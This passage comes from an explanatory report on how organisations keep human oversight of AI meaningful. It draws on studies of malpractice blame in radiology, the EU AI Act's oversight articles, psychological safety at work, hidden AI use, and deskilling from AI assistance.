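| 2026 | AI found it, and the radiologist read the scan before and after seeing the AI's result | 53% |

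The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of the AI's all-clear results that are wrong. Knowing that the AI sometimes missed things seems to have made people more forgiving of a radiologist who missed the same thing. According to Penn State's more general account, jurors blamed radiologists less when they knew the AI's error rates.

The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that in the 2026 experiment, 106 of 142 people found a breach of duty when the radiologist read the scan once, and 74 of 140 did when the radiologist read it twice. The difference was 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 11 to 33. The radiologist made the same mistake in both versions and the patient suffered the same brain damage, so the second reading protected only the radiologist. The experiment can't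 show whether jurors were influenced by the number of readings or by the radiologist having formed an opinion before seeing the AI's.

The jurors weren't necessarily being unreasonable, because dismissing a correct warning is arguably worse than missing something without one. But jurors hear only about the warnings that a radiologist was wrong to dismiss, and not about the false alarms that the same radiologist dismissed correctly. This is a good reason to tell them the AI's error rates.

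A simple calculation shows how blame can push a reviewer to defer. Let *p* be the chance that the AI's output is wrong, *W* the blame for overruling an output that was right, and *A* the blame for accepting one that was wrong. A reviewer who wants to minimise blame will overrule only if

pA > (1 − p)W, or equivalently p > W/(W + A).

If wrongly overruling the AI does as much harm as wrongly accepting its output, the office does best when handlers overrule whenever p, the probability that the output is wrong, is above 0.5. Handlers have a reason to do this if both mistakes bring equal blame. But if overruling a correct output brings four times as much blame as accepting a wrong one, the threshold rises to 0.8. A handler who is 70% sure that the AI's figure of £2,400 is wrong will then leave it in place, although changing it would be right seven times out of ten.

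In radiology, missing a bleed usually does more harm than ordering an unnecessary scan, so radiologists should dismiss an AI's warning only if they are fairly sure it is wrong. But fear of blame may make them more cautious than the harm to patients justifies. Grayson Baird, who worked on the 2026 study, says that when radiologists wrongly disagree with AI, "this will be used against you". The extra caution would cause patients anxiety and lead to unnecessary tests.

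Neither experiment measured what radiologists do, so applying the jurors' results to radiologists is an inference. The jurors also read short descriptions of made-up cases, and most real malpractice claims settle out of court. The experiments show that blame depends on what the AI found, but they don't measure how strongly this affects decisions in a hospital.

An employer can't control a jury, but it can investigate wrongly accepted outputs as seriously as wrong overrides, and promise not to discipline staff who overruled the AI on reasonable, recorded grounds. It should judge those grounds by what the reviewer could have known at the time. Recording a first judgement before the AI's answer appears, as described in "Giving people evidence that does not come from the AI", may also help reviewers defend themselves later. However, a second reading takes time, and a token first reading would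 be no real defence.

### When the reviewer takes the blame for the system

Reviewers can also get the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation instead.

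The EDPS discusses a 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver had been watching a television show on a phone. US investigators found that this distraction had delayed the driver's response, but also that Uber's design hadn't done enough to keep the driver attentive. Merely replacing the driver would have left the next one with the same dull job. The EDPS recommends that investigations also look at how the system contributed, for example by producing too many alerts.

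Green (2022) makes a broader version of this argument in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Green reviewed such policies and concluded that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies expect. The policies therefore create a false sense of security and let government agencies and software suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm their algorithms do. If something goes wrong, an agency can point out that a human had the final say.

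Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and decide whether to approve it. In Poland, the ministry would have had to show before 2014 that counsellors could spot and correct wrong profiles in a five-minute interview.

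Laux agrees with Green that overseers are often unreliable and that the solution lies in how institutions work, but sees this unreliability as something to design around. Democracies don't assume that officials are competent and honest, so they hold elections, divide powers and let people go to court. Laux calls this *institutionalised distrust* and proposes six principles for applying it to AI oversight. The table illustrates them with the Polish job centres.

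| Laux's principle | What it could have meant in Poland |
|---|---|
| Justification | The ministry publishes its reasons for profiling and tests whether counsellors can correct it |
| Periodical mandates | The outside auditors who check the system change every few years |
| Collective decisions | Two counsellors assess some cases separately |
| Limited competence of institutions | The ministry that designed the algorithm doesn't also police the overrides |
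| Justiciability and accountability | Unemployed people can appeal against their profile |
| Transparency | The ministry publishes the scoring rules and the override rate |

Laux distinguishes people who help make the original decision from those who review it afterwards, such as auditors and appeal bodies. Both groups may lack skill or have the wrong incentives, but the remedies differ. Rotating auditors, for instance, makes it harder for the companies they audit to win them over, but gives them less time to learn how a system works. Laux accepts this trade-off and suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of competence.

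Laux also supports Green's demand for evidence, with a reservation. Testing oversight is fairly straightforward if the goal is to avoid deaths and injuries. It is harder if the goal is fairness, because people must first agree on what a fair result is.

One objection to adding overseers is that they will have the same weaknesses as the existing ones. If two recruiters both put the employer's interests first, having both assess an applicant won't make the decision fairer. Poland also shows that distrust can do harm when it is directed only at the staff and not at the software. The ministry built in a check on its counsellors, but the software singled out those who disagreed with its results, which gave them another reason to accept them.

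Still, the Polish case supports Laux on the value of outside checks. The audit office examined the system, a digital rights group went to court to obtain the scoring rules, and the human rights commissioner took the case to the Constitutional Court. These institutions corrected what individual counsellors couldn't, but it took them about five years. An organisation that wants faster correction needs its own appeal process, run by someone who doesn't answer to the people who chose the software.

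### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act splits responsibility for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems between *providers*, who develop them, and *deployers*, the organisations that use them. An AI that shortlists job applicants is high-risk, but one that suggests payouts for burst pipes probably is not.

Article 14 is mainly about design. Providers must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

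- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor how it is working
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

The provider builds some oversight measures into the system and identifies others for the deployer to carry out. For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two competent people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

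Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it seems to present a serious risk, they must suspend its use and notify the provider and the authorities. They must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace.

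These duties do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the high-risk rules were due to take effect. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the rules for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) says the delay was partly to give companies the necessary technical standards and guidelines first.

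The amendments do not appear to have changed the oversight duties themselves. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes as later deadlines, new bans, broader permission to process personal data when looking for bias, and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. A deployer drafting a policy should still check the wording of both articles in the amended Act.

Articles 14 and 26 cover formal permission and a working override better than they cover the other things reviewers need. Neither says how long a review should take, when a reviewer should overrule the AI, or how an employer should treat someone who does so and turns out to be wrong. "Necessary support" could be read to include enough time, but it doesn't have to be. A deployer could therefore name a trained reviewer with written authority and still give that person four minutes per case. ("Choosing how fast to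 decide" covers output targets, including those in Australia's Robodebt scheme.)

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a significant decision made solely by automated means. A company can't avoid this rule just by having someone click "approve". According to official guidance quoted by Laux, human oversight must be more than "a token gesture" and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. An organisation may struggle to show this if its reviewers almost never change anything.

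Levitina (2024) argues in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* that organisations should keep testing whether their human oversight works, because untested oversight may fail to protect the people affected and could even leave them worse off.

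## Making it safe to report doubts and mistakes

An organisation can't tell whether its oversight works if the people doing it keep their doubts to themselves. A claims handler with full authority to change a payout may still keep quiet about a figure that looks odd for fear of seeming slow, or about a past mistake for fear of seeming careless.

*Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999) defines team psychological safety as a shared belief that the team is safe for taking interpersonal risks, such as asking for help or admitting an error. Psychological safety is a property of the team more than of the company, so two teams on the same floor can differ a great deal.

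### The hospital units with more errors

Edmondson's interest in the subject began with a surprising result. In a 1996 study, which Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarises, Edmondson expected hospital units with better leadership and working relationships to have fewer drug errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight units by reading patients' charts, visiting the wards and collecting confidential reports. Nurses, doctors and pharmacists rated their unit and its nurse manager in a separate survey, which 159 of 289 people returned.

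The better-rated units had more detected errors. The rate of detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per thousand patient days. Its correlation with ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean that both measures ranked the units identically.

Edmondson's explanation was that staff in the better-led units were more willing to report errors. Two further results support this. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but only 0.31, which was not statistically significant, for errors that also appeared in the charts. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error data nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates apart from one unit that was clearly out of place. According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, managers in the more open units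 discussed their own mistakes with staff, while a nurse in a punitive unit recalled being made to feel like a naughty two-year-old.

The study covered only eight units, and the survey's direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of only 0.55 with the error rate, which was not significant. Edmondson also accepts that the study couldn't separate the errors people made from those that became known. It therefore doesn't show that open units were safer for patients.

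It does show why a count of reported errors is hard to interpret. The count is

errors reported = errors made × share noticed × share of noticed errors reported.

Suppose one claims team makes 40 errors a month, notices 75% of them and reports 80% of those, which gives 24 reports. Another team makes 60 errors, notices half of them and reports 20% of those, which gives 6. A director who sees only the reports would think the second team was four times as careful, and might ask the first team to copy it.

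### The 51 manufacturing teams

The 1999 study tested the idea at an office furniture manufacturer. In 51 teams, 427 members rated their team's psychological safety and its *learning behaviour*, which includes asking for help, seeking feedback and talking about errors. Outside managers who received each team's work also rated the team's learning behaviour and performance.

Psychological safety correlated at 0.80 with the members' ratings of learning behaviour and at 0.60 with the outside managers' ratings. The lower figure is better evidence, because someone who is generally happy with their team may give it high marks on everything. Members' ratings of learning behaviour correlated at 0.52 with the outsiders' ratings of performance. When Edmondson used both safety and learning behaviour to predict performance, only learning behaviour remained significant. This fits the theory that feeling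 safe improves results only if people use the freedom to ask questions and discuss mistakes.

This evidence is correlational and comes from one company at one time. Success may make people feel safe, or a good team leader may produce both success and safety. A later meta-analysis by Frazier and colleagues supported most of the links it tested, but the State of Michigan's *Questions about Psychological Safety Answered* notes that many of them were only moderate.

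### Why safety differs from comfort and low standards

Edmondson distinguishes psychological safety from closeness, because members of a close team may be less willing to challenge one another. If claims handlers have lunch together every day and never question each other's payouts, the team is comfortable, but nobody knows how the others would react if someone did.

People can feel safe reporting mistakes and still take them seriously. In one of the hospital units, a nurse said that "mistakes are serious, because of the toxicity of the drugs", and that this was why staff were never afraid to tell the nurse manager. A claims manager can likewise insist that the team reopen every wrong settlement and still thank the handler who pointed one out.

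Speaking up has a cost even in a safe team, because it takes time. Edmondson suggests that it may reduce efficiency in highly routine work that needs little improvement. ("Choosing how fast to decide" covers this trade-off.)

### What people need to be able to say about AI

Edmondson's studies did not involve AI, so applying them to it is an inference, but a reasonable one, because the worry about looking incompetent is much the same. People in the claims office need to be able to say at least four things.

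| What a handler needs to say | Why they may keep quiet | What can happen if they do |
|---|---|---|
| "I used a chatbot to write this" | Colleagues may think them lazy, or the rules may forbid it | Nobody checks the text for invented facts |
| "I don't understand where this £2,400 comes from" | Everyone else seems to understand | They approve a figure they can't judge |
| "The AI's summary named the wrong policy" | They approved two similar summaries last week | Colleagues go on receiving the same error |
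| "I think you and the AI are wrong about Contractor B" | The manager wants the change | The executive never hears the objection |

West Midlands Police seem to have had the first problem, when nobody at first told the chief constable about the use of Copilot.

Reporting an AI error matters even when the handler has already fixed it. A person's mistake usually affects only their own files, but an AI that misreads one type of policy may do so for every handler in the office. A handler who corrects the summary without reporting the error protects one claimant but does not fix the cause.

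An AI recommendation may make it even harder to disagree with a manager. An employee who objects has to challenge both the manager's preference and an analysis that looks neutral, even if the manager got it by asking a leading question.

### Hidden AI use and the penalty for disclosing it

Many people hide their use of AI at work. KPMG and the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people worldwide, and Business Insider's *Researchers asked almost 50,000 people how they use AI* reports that 57% of employees hid their use and presented AI-generated work as their own. WalkMe, a software company owned by SAP, surveyed over 1,000 American workers in 2025 and found that 48.8% of them, and 53.4% of top executives, hid their AI use to avoid judgement (Fortune, 2025).

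Workers may be becoming more honest about AI. Fortune's *Workers are lying less about AI* (2026) reports that 32.5% of the 2,037 workers in WalkMe's 2026 survey admitted passing off AI-generated work as their own, down from 48.7% a year earlier. The share who admitted pretending to know about AI in a meeting fell from 45.2% to 28.3%. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* reports that nearly 80% of 1,006 American office workers surveyed said they were open about using AI.

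These surveys don't establish how common it is for people to hide their AI use. Their questions differed, and a person who is usually open may still have hidden it once. WalkMe and Atlassian also sell workplace software, so they have a commercial interest in the problems they describe.

Employees also stay silent for reasons other than fear. In a survey by Slingshot, another software vendor, 45% of employees kept their AI use quiet. BetaNews' *Almost half of Gen Z hide their AI use at work* reports that the youngest workers worried about being judged or seeming to cut corners, while older ones tended to see no need to mention it. A team where it feels safer to speak up might help the younger workers, but the older ones may only need a clear rule about what to disclose.

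The workers who fear judgement seem to have good reason. Atlassian also ran an experiment in which 961 American office workers rated the same email from an imaginary colleague. The only difference was a short note on how the colleague had done the work, which either mentioned AI or didn't. Participants were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the colleague for a prominent project if the note mentioned AI. Because the email was identical, this is causal evidence of a penalty, though only for an imaginary colleague. Atlassian's claim that people rated AI users "10x lazier" is hard to interpret without the underlying percentages, since a rise from 2% to 20% and one from 5% to 50% are both tenfold.

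When the colleague said they had used AI to support the team and client, 51% would recommend them, compared with 43% when the reason was to save their own time. Both did worse than a colleague who didn't mention AI, so someone who cares only about their own reputation would do better to say nothing. An organisation can remove that choice by having the software mark AI-assisted passages in everyone's work, so that nobody stands out for disclosing it.

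Atlassian recommends a culture that celebrates AI use, because the laziness penalty almost disappeared among participants from such workplaces. This part of the evidence is correlational, since participants described their own teams and people in those teams may differ in other ways. The advice could also backfire, because people who can easily admit using AI in such a culture may still find it awkward to report that it was wrong. Molly Sands, who leads Atlassian's research team, says that in the technology industry someone who doesn't use AI is "the one who has to explain yourself". Reviewers need to feel safe admitting that they used AI and also saying that they don't trust it.

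### Why using AI is not the same as judging it well

*Safety First* (Reich, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,257 employees of a global consulting firm about psychological safety and whether they used AI tools in their regular work. Just over half (55.7%) did. Each extra point on the safety scale was associated with 30% higher odds of using AI (95% confidence interval 13% to 49%). This corresponds to the difference between a 56% chance of using it and a chance of about 62%. The difference is modest, especially as most employees' scores were close together, which makes a full point a large gap.

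Among people who already used AI, psychological safety did not significantly predict how often they used it or how long they had been using it. Reich and colleagues suggest that trying an unfamiliar tool risks embarrassment, whereas habit and usefulness matter more later. The survey can't confirm this because respondents described their own behaviour at a single point in time, and the researchers didn't account for how useful each person found the tools or how experienced they were with technology.

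More importantly for oversight, none of these measures shows whether people used AI well. A handler who accepts every summary without opening the file counts as an adopter, while one who stopped using the tool after it kept naming the wrong policy does not, even if stopping was the better judgement. If psychological safety only encouraged people to start using AI, it could expose them to more AI errors. To show that it improves judgement, a study would have to measure whether people in psychologically safer teams catch or report more of the AI's errors without rejecting more of its correct output.

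### Using AI as a standing critic

If people are reluctant to disagree, an organisation might have an AI do it instead, since software has no career to protect. The advice in the discussion of persuasive chatbots, to have a separate AI criticise a recommendation, relies on this. But constant criticism from an AI may make it harder for people to speak up.

*The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration* (Yan, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 905 people in groups of three. Each group had ten minutes of text chat to rank items for surviving a plane crash in the cold, discuss an ethical dilemma about a self-driving car, or invent a film plot. The researchers randomly assigned each group to have three people or to include one or two AIs instructed to be either supportive or contrarian. Participants didn't know that any teammate might be an AI, and they identified only 31% of the AIs.

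Afterwards, participants rated psychological safety on Edmondson's scale. The table shows how far, in standard deviations, ratings in groups with contrarian AIs differed from those in all-human groups.

| Task | Two people, one contrarian AI | One person, two contrarian AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Film plot | −0.67 | −0.88 |
| Ethical dilemma | −0.07 | −0.58 |
| Survival ranking | −0.31 | −0.60 |

The evidence is clearest for the film plot, where both drops remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The other estimates are less certain, and the study does not firmly establish whether the effect differs between tasks. Supportive AIs did not significantly change psychological safety.

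However, a contrarian AI was sometimes useful. On the survival task, people who worked with one other person and one contrarian AI improved their own rankings by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups. Yan and colleagues see a trade-off between better analysis and a worse group climate. Another explanation for the improvement is that the AI had better information about survival, since people who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human groups.

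Participants were randomly assigned, so this evidence is causal, but it comes from strangers who spent ten minutes together and mostly thought they were talking to people. In an office where everyone knows the critic is software, its objections might hurt less, or staff might ignore them. Making the AI more polite may not be enough, because Yan and colleagues could trace little of the drop in safety to the kinds of words it used.

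A sensible compromise, though none of these studies tested it, is to use the AI critic before the meeting instead of during it. The analyst who recommends Contractor B could ask an AI for the three strongest objections, check them against the evidence, and bring those that hold up. The criticism is then aimed at a document instead of a colleague's remark. The chair should still ask people for their own objections, because staff who expect the AI to disagree may stop doing so themselves.

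### How leaders respond to bad news

Organisations have little firm evidence on how to make it safer for teams to report doubts and mistakes. *Psychological Safety in Software Engineering Teams* (Manzoor, Akbar and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found many suggested practices but limited evidence that they work or last.

The immediate manager's behaviour is the most promising place to start. In Edmondson's 1999 study, teams with supportive leaders and adequate resources and information tended to feel safer, although the link with leadership fell just short of statistical significance once the analysis included resources and information. There is similar evidence from nursing. Infection Control Today's *Patient safety improves when leaders walk safety talk* describes a survey of 54 Belgian nursing teams that asked whether head nurses' actions matched their words, then measured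 error reporting six months later. Relias Media's *Nurses speak up when they feel safe, study says* reports that when head nurses' actions did match their words, nurses didn't feel torn between following safety rules and speaking up when someone had broken them. This evidence is also correlational, though measuring reporting later makes it somewhat stronger than a single survey.

When a handler says that the AI's summary named the wrong policy, the manager's first question should be about the summary, such as "What did you see?" or "Could other files have the same problem?" If the manager asks "Why didn't you spot this on Monday?", everyone listening learns to keep quiet. Managers can also describe an AI error they missed themselves. If they favour a recommendation, they can collect the team's written views before giving their own.

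### Incident reports without blame

An AI incident report should take a few minutes to complete. It should record what the AI produced, what the evidence shows, how the person noticed the error, and whether it reached a customer. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* adds that people who slow down work to raise a safety concern need explicit protection, because a handler who stops to report a fault may miss the day's target.

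Reporting without blame needs limits that staff know in advance. The office could promise not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest mistake, including approving a wrong output. The promise would not cover deliberate concealment or claiming checks that were never done.

TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* describes a survey in which 72% of AI users at organisations with at least 1,500 people admitted using AI when they believed it was against the rules. Many of these people will probably not report an AI error if doing so means admitting they broke the rules. An organisation could offer an amnesty to anyone who reports an error from an unapproved tool, then either approve the tool or explain why it is unsafe.

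Anonymous reports protect the reporter, but nobody can ask them which file was affected. A compromise is to let staff report to someone outside their line of management, who knows their name and doesn't pass it on. That person should tell the reporter what happened next, because people may stop reporting if nothing seems to change.

### Review meetings on AI errors

Teams can use a short monthly meeting to turn these reports into changes. The claims team might discuss one AI error that a handler caught, one that got through, and one correct output that a handler wrongly changed. Including the last case shows that the aim is good judgement, not just finding fault with the AI.

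*Human Resilience in the AI Era* suggests using meetings to ask where a useful correction came from and how long it took to reach the right person. If every difficult case ends up with the same specialist, the team may look well organised but will struggle when that specialist is on holiday. The paper does not report a trial of such meetings.

For each error, the team should also ask what would have revealed it sooner, agree on one change, and name the person who will make it. For the wrong-policy summaries, the change might be to add a box where handlers enter the policy number from the original contract.

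Managers shouldn't set a target for fewer reports, since the easiest way to meet it is to stop reporting. If reports rise from 6 to 24 a month after the meetings begin, the AI may have got worse or staff may have become more honest. Seeded errors can help distinguish the two, because the office knows how many it planted. "Measuring whether human judgement is still reliable" explains how to use them.

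## Training people and keeping their unaided skill

A claims handler who feels safe reporting a wrong policy number still has to notice that it is wrong. Training has to teach handlers which errors their AI typically makes, give them practice at finding those errors, and maintain their ability to settle a claim without the AI. A half-day introduction to a new tool can cover the typical errors, but it can hardly provide enough practice or maintain that ability.

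| Training task | What it could consist of in the claims office | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the AI's typical errors | A list of real errors, such as a wrong policy or a missed room, with how often each occurs | After every AI update, and when staff report a new kind of error |
| Practising detection | Old files with known answers, some with a wrong AI summary. Handlers decide, then see the answers | Monthly at first, then quarterly if results hold up |
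| Keeping the unaided skill | Settling some claims with no AI output, and learning how they turned out | Every week |

The intervals are only starting points, since none of the studies in this section varied how often people practised.

Handlers can't compile the list of typical errors from their own experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a sepsis-prediction model that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone tested it independently. A check of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians hadn't recognised this because they saw the alerts one patient at a time. Someone has to count the AI's errors across the whole office and tell the people who review its work.

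### Why experience is not enough

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, the 2023 experiment by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues mentioned earlier, tested whether long experience makes such training unnecessary. Its 27 radiologists rated each mammogram on a standard scale while seeing suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

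| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped. The most experienced group got more than twice as many of the misleading cases right as the least experienced group, but still got over half of them wrong. The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestions were right (middle column), so a manager who saw only those results couldn't have told who would catch an error.

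The percentages don't transfer to a real clinic, because the AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than products in use, and no patient depended on the answers. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a similar pattern among people who read X-ray images before and after seeing an AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 among students. Correct feedback raised it by about 13 points, both overall and among students.

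Reviewers can also make mistakes when the AI overlooks something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. For cancers the AI had failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and included an unusually high share of AI errors, but it supports adding omissions to the list of typical errors. A handler trained only to question what the summary contains may not check whether it has left out a room.

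### What AI-literacy courses have achieved

If experience isn't enough, the next thing to try is a course on AI and its weaknesses. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, researchers tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In mid-2025 each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

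Doctors given ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors inserted in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the three cases with errors accounted for the whole gap, the loss averaged about 28 points per case. Doctors could choose whether to use ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

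The trial shows that these doctors were still vulnerable to serious errors after 20 hours of training. It doesn't prove that the course was useless. As Sánchez points out, every doctor in the trial had taken it, so nobody knows how much worse untrained doctors would have done.

The same design gap weakens a more encouraging result. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, trained doctors scored 71.4% with a language model and 42.6% without one. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. The researchers take the doctors' results as support for AI education, but the trial varied access to the model, not training. In an earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which did not test training, doctors scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Training might explain why only one of the two trials found a benefit. But the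 doctors without a model scored far higher in Goh's trial, which left less room for improvement.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), Hayden, Blanco and colleagues gave 185 medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses for one case before and after consulting a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Students whose accuracy stayed the same rated the AI as less influential than either of these groups did, so the students could apparently tell that the AI had influenced them but not whether it had helped. The study had no comparison group without the lecture. Hayden and colleagues recommend that a teacher go through the case afterwards, which at least lets the teacher tell each student whether the AI made their diagnoses more or less accurate.

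The evidence is better for reminders at the moment of decision. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training received ChatGPT recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. Some doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The ratings and traffic lights were based on the outputs of three other kinds of language model. The doctors who saw this extra information scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

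The trial tested the overall accuracy figure and the case-by-case warnings together, so either might explain the improvement. This matters for training because a course can teach people the accuracy figure but can't warn them about a particular file. The warnings would also fail wherever the other models make the same mistake.

None of these trials compared trained with untrained people, so it is still unknown whether a short course improves the catch rate. An organisation therefore shouldn't count attendance as evidence that its reviewers can find errors.

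### Losing a skill

Reviewers need to know the work itself as well as the AI's weaknesses. AI assistance can weaken skills people already have or prevent them from developing those skills, and the two problems need different remedies. A handler who priced repairs by hand for ten years may get rusty and recover with practice, but a recruit who has only ever approved the AI's figures would have to learn pricing for the first time.

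The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without the AI. In the three months before the centres introduced it, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after, they did so in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

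The study wasn't randomised, so something else may also have changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urges caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The study also can't separate lost ability from reduced effort. Doctors used to seeing a highlighted box may still recognise an adenoma well but search less carefully when there is no box. Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that overreliance on the AI might partly explain the result.

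A later trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of procedures in which doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

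| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers allowed for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the removal were somewhere between 24% lower and 12% higher than before the AI. The Polish study's adjusted estimate, a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma, is outside that range, but it is also uncertain.

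The Norwegian result weakens the case that AI causes deskilling but doesn't refute it. The experienced doctors got no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. The Norwegian measure also left out polyps under 5 mm, so a doctor could have become worse at spotting these without any change in the result. In an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez reviews, small adenomas accounted for much of the AI's benefit. The Norwegian doctors also worked without the AI for a whole phase, which gave them time to get used to searching alone again, whereas the Polish doctors did their unaided procedures after AI had become part of routine practice.

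Experienced staff may therefore lose some of their unaided skill, but how much is unknown. If the Polish result is right, the loss appeared within three months, so an annual refresher would come too late to prevent it.

### Never acquiring it

The evidence on beginners includes randomised experiments. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a software library for running several tasks at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two coding tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

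People with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz and weren't significantly faster. However, all of them finished both tasks, while four people in the other group didn't. The largest gap was in finding faults in code, which is the skill a reviewer of AI-written code needs most. Shen and Tamkin think people without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to solve them alone.

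The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had it find and fix faults | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
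| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have asked better questions. Still, the results in the table suggest that it is more useful to ask recruits how they used AI than whether they used it. The people who asked it only about concepts learned a fair amount and took little more time than those who handed everything over to it.

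A quiz taken minutes later is weak evidence of skill after a year, but researchers have seen the same problem over longer periods. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites a randomised trial with about 1,000 high-school students, in which a basic GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who hadn't. That comparison is weaker evidence, because people who struggle are more likely to ask for help.

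Some learners do well with AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without an AI. The AI-trained doctors scored better on quality measures when they later worked independently, but the study was retrospective and included only six people. In a trial cited in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures.

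These results may differ because AI harms learning when it does the part that the learner needs to practise. The maths tutor could supply answers, whereas people in the communication trial did the talking themselves. This explanation is uncertain because the trials compared different tools and didn't observe how people were thinking.

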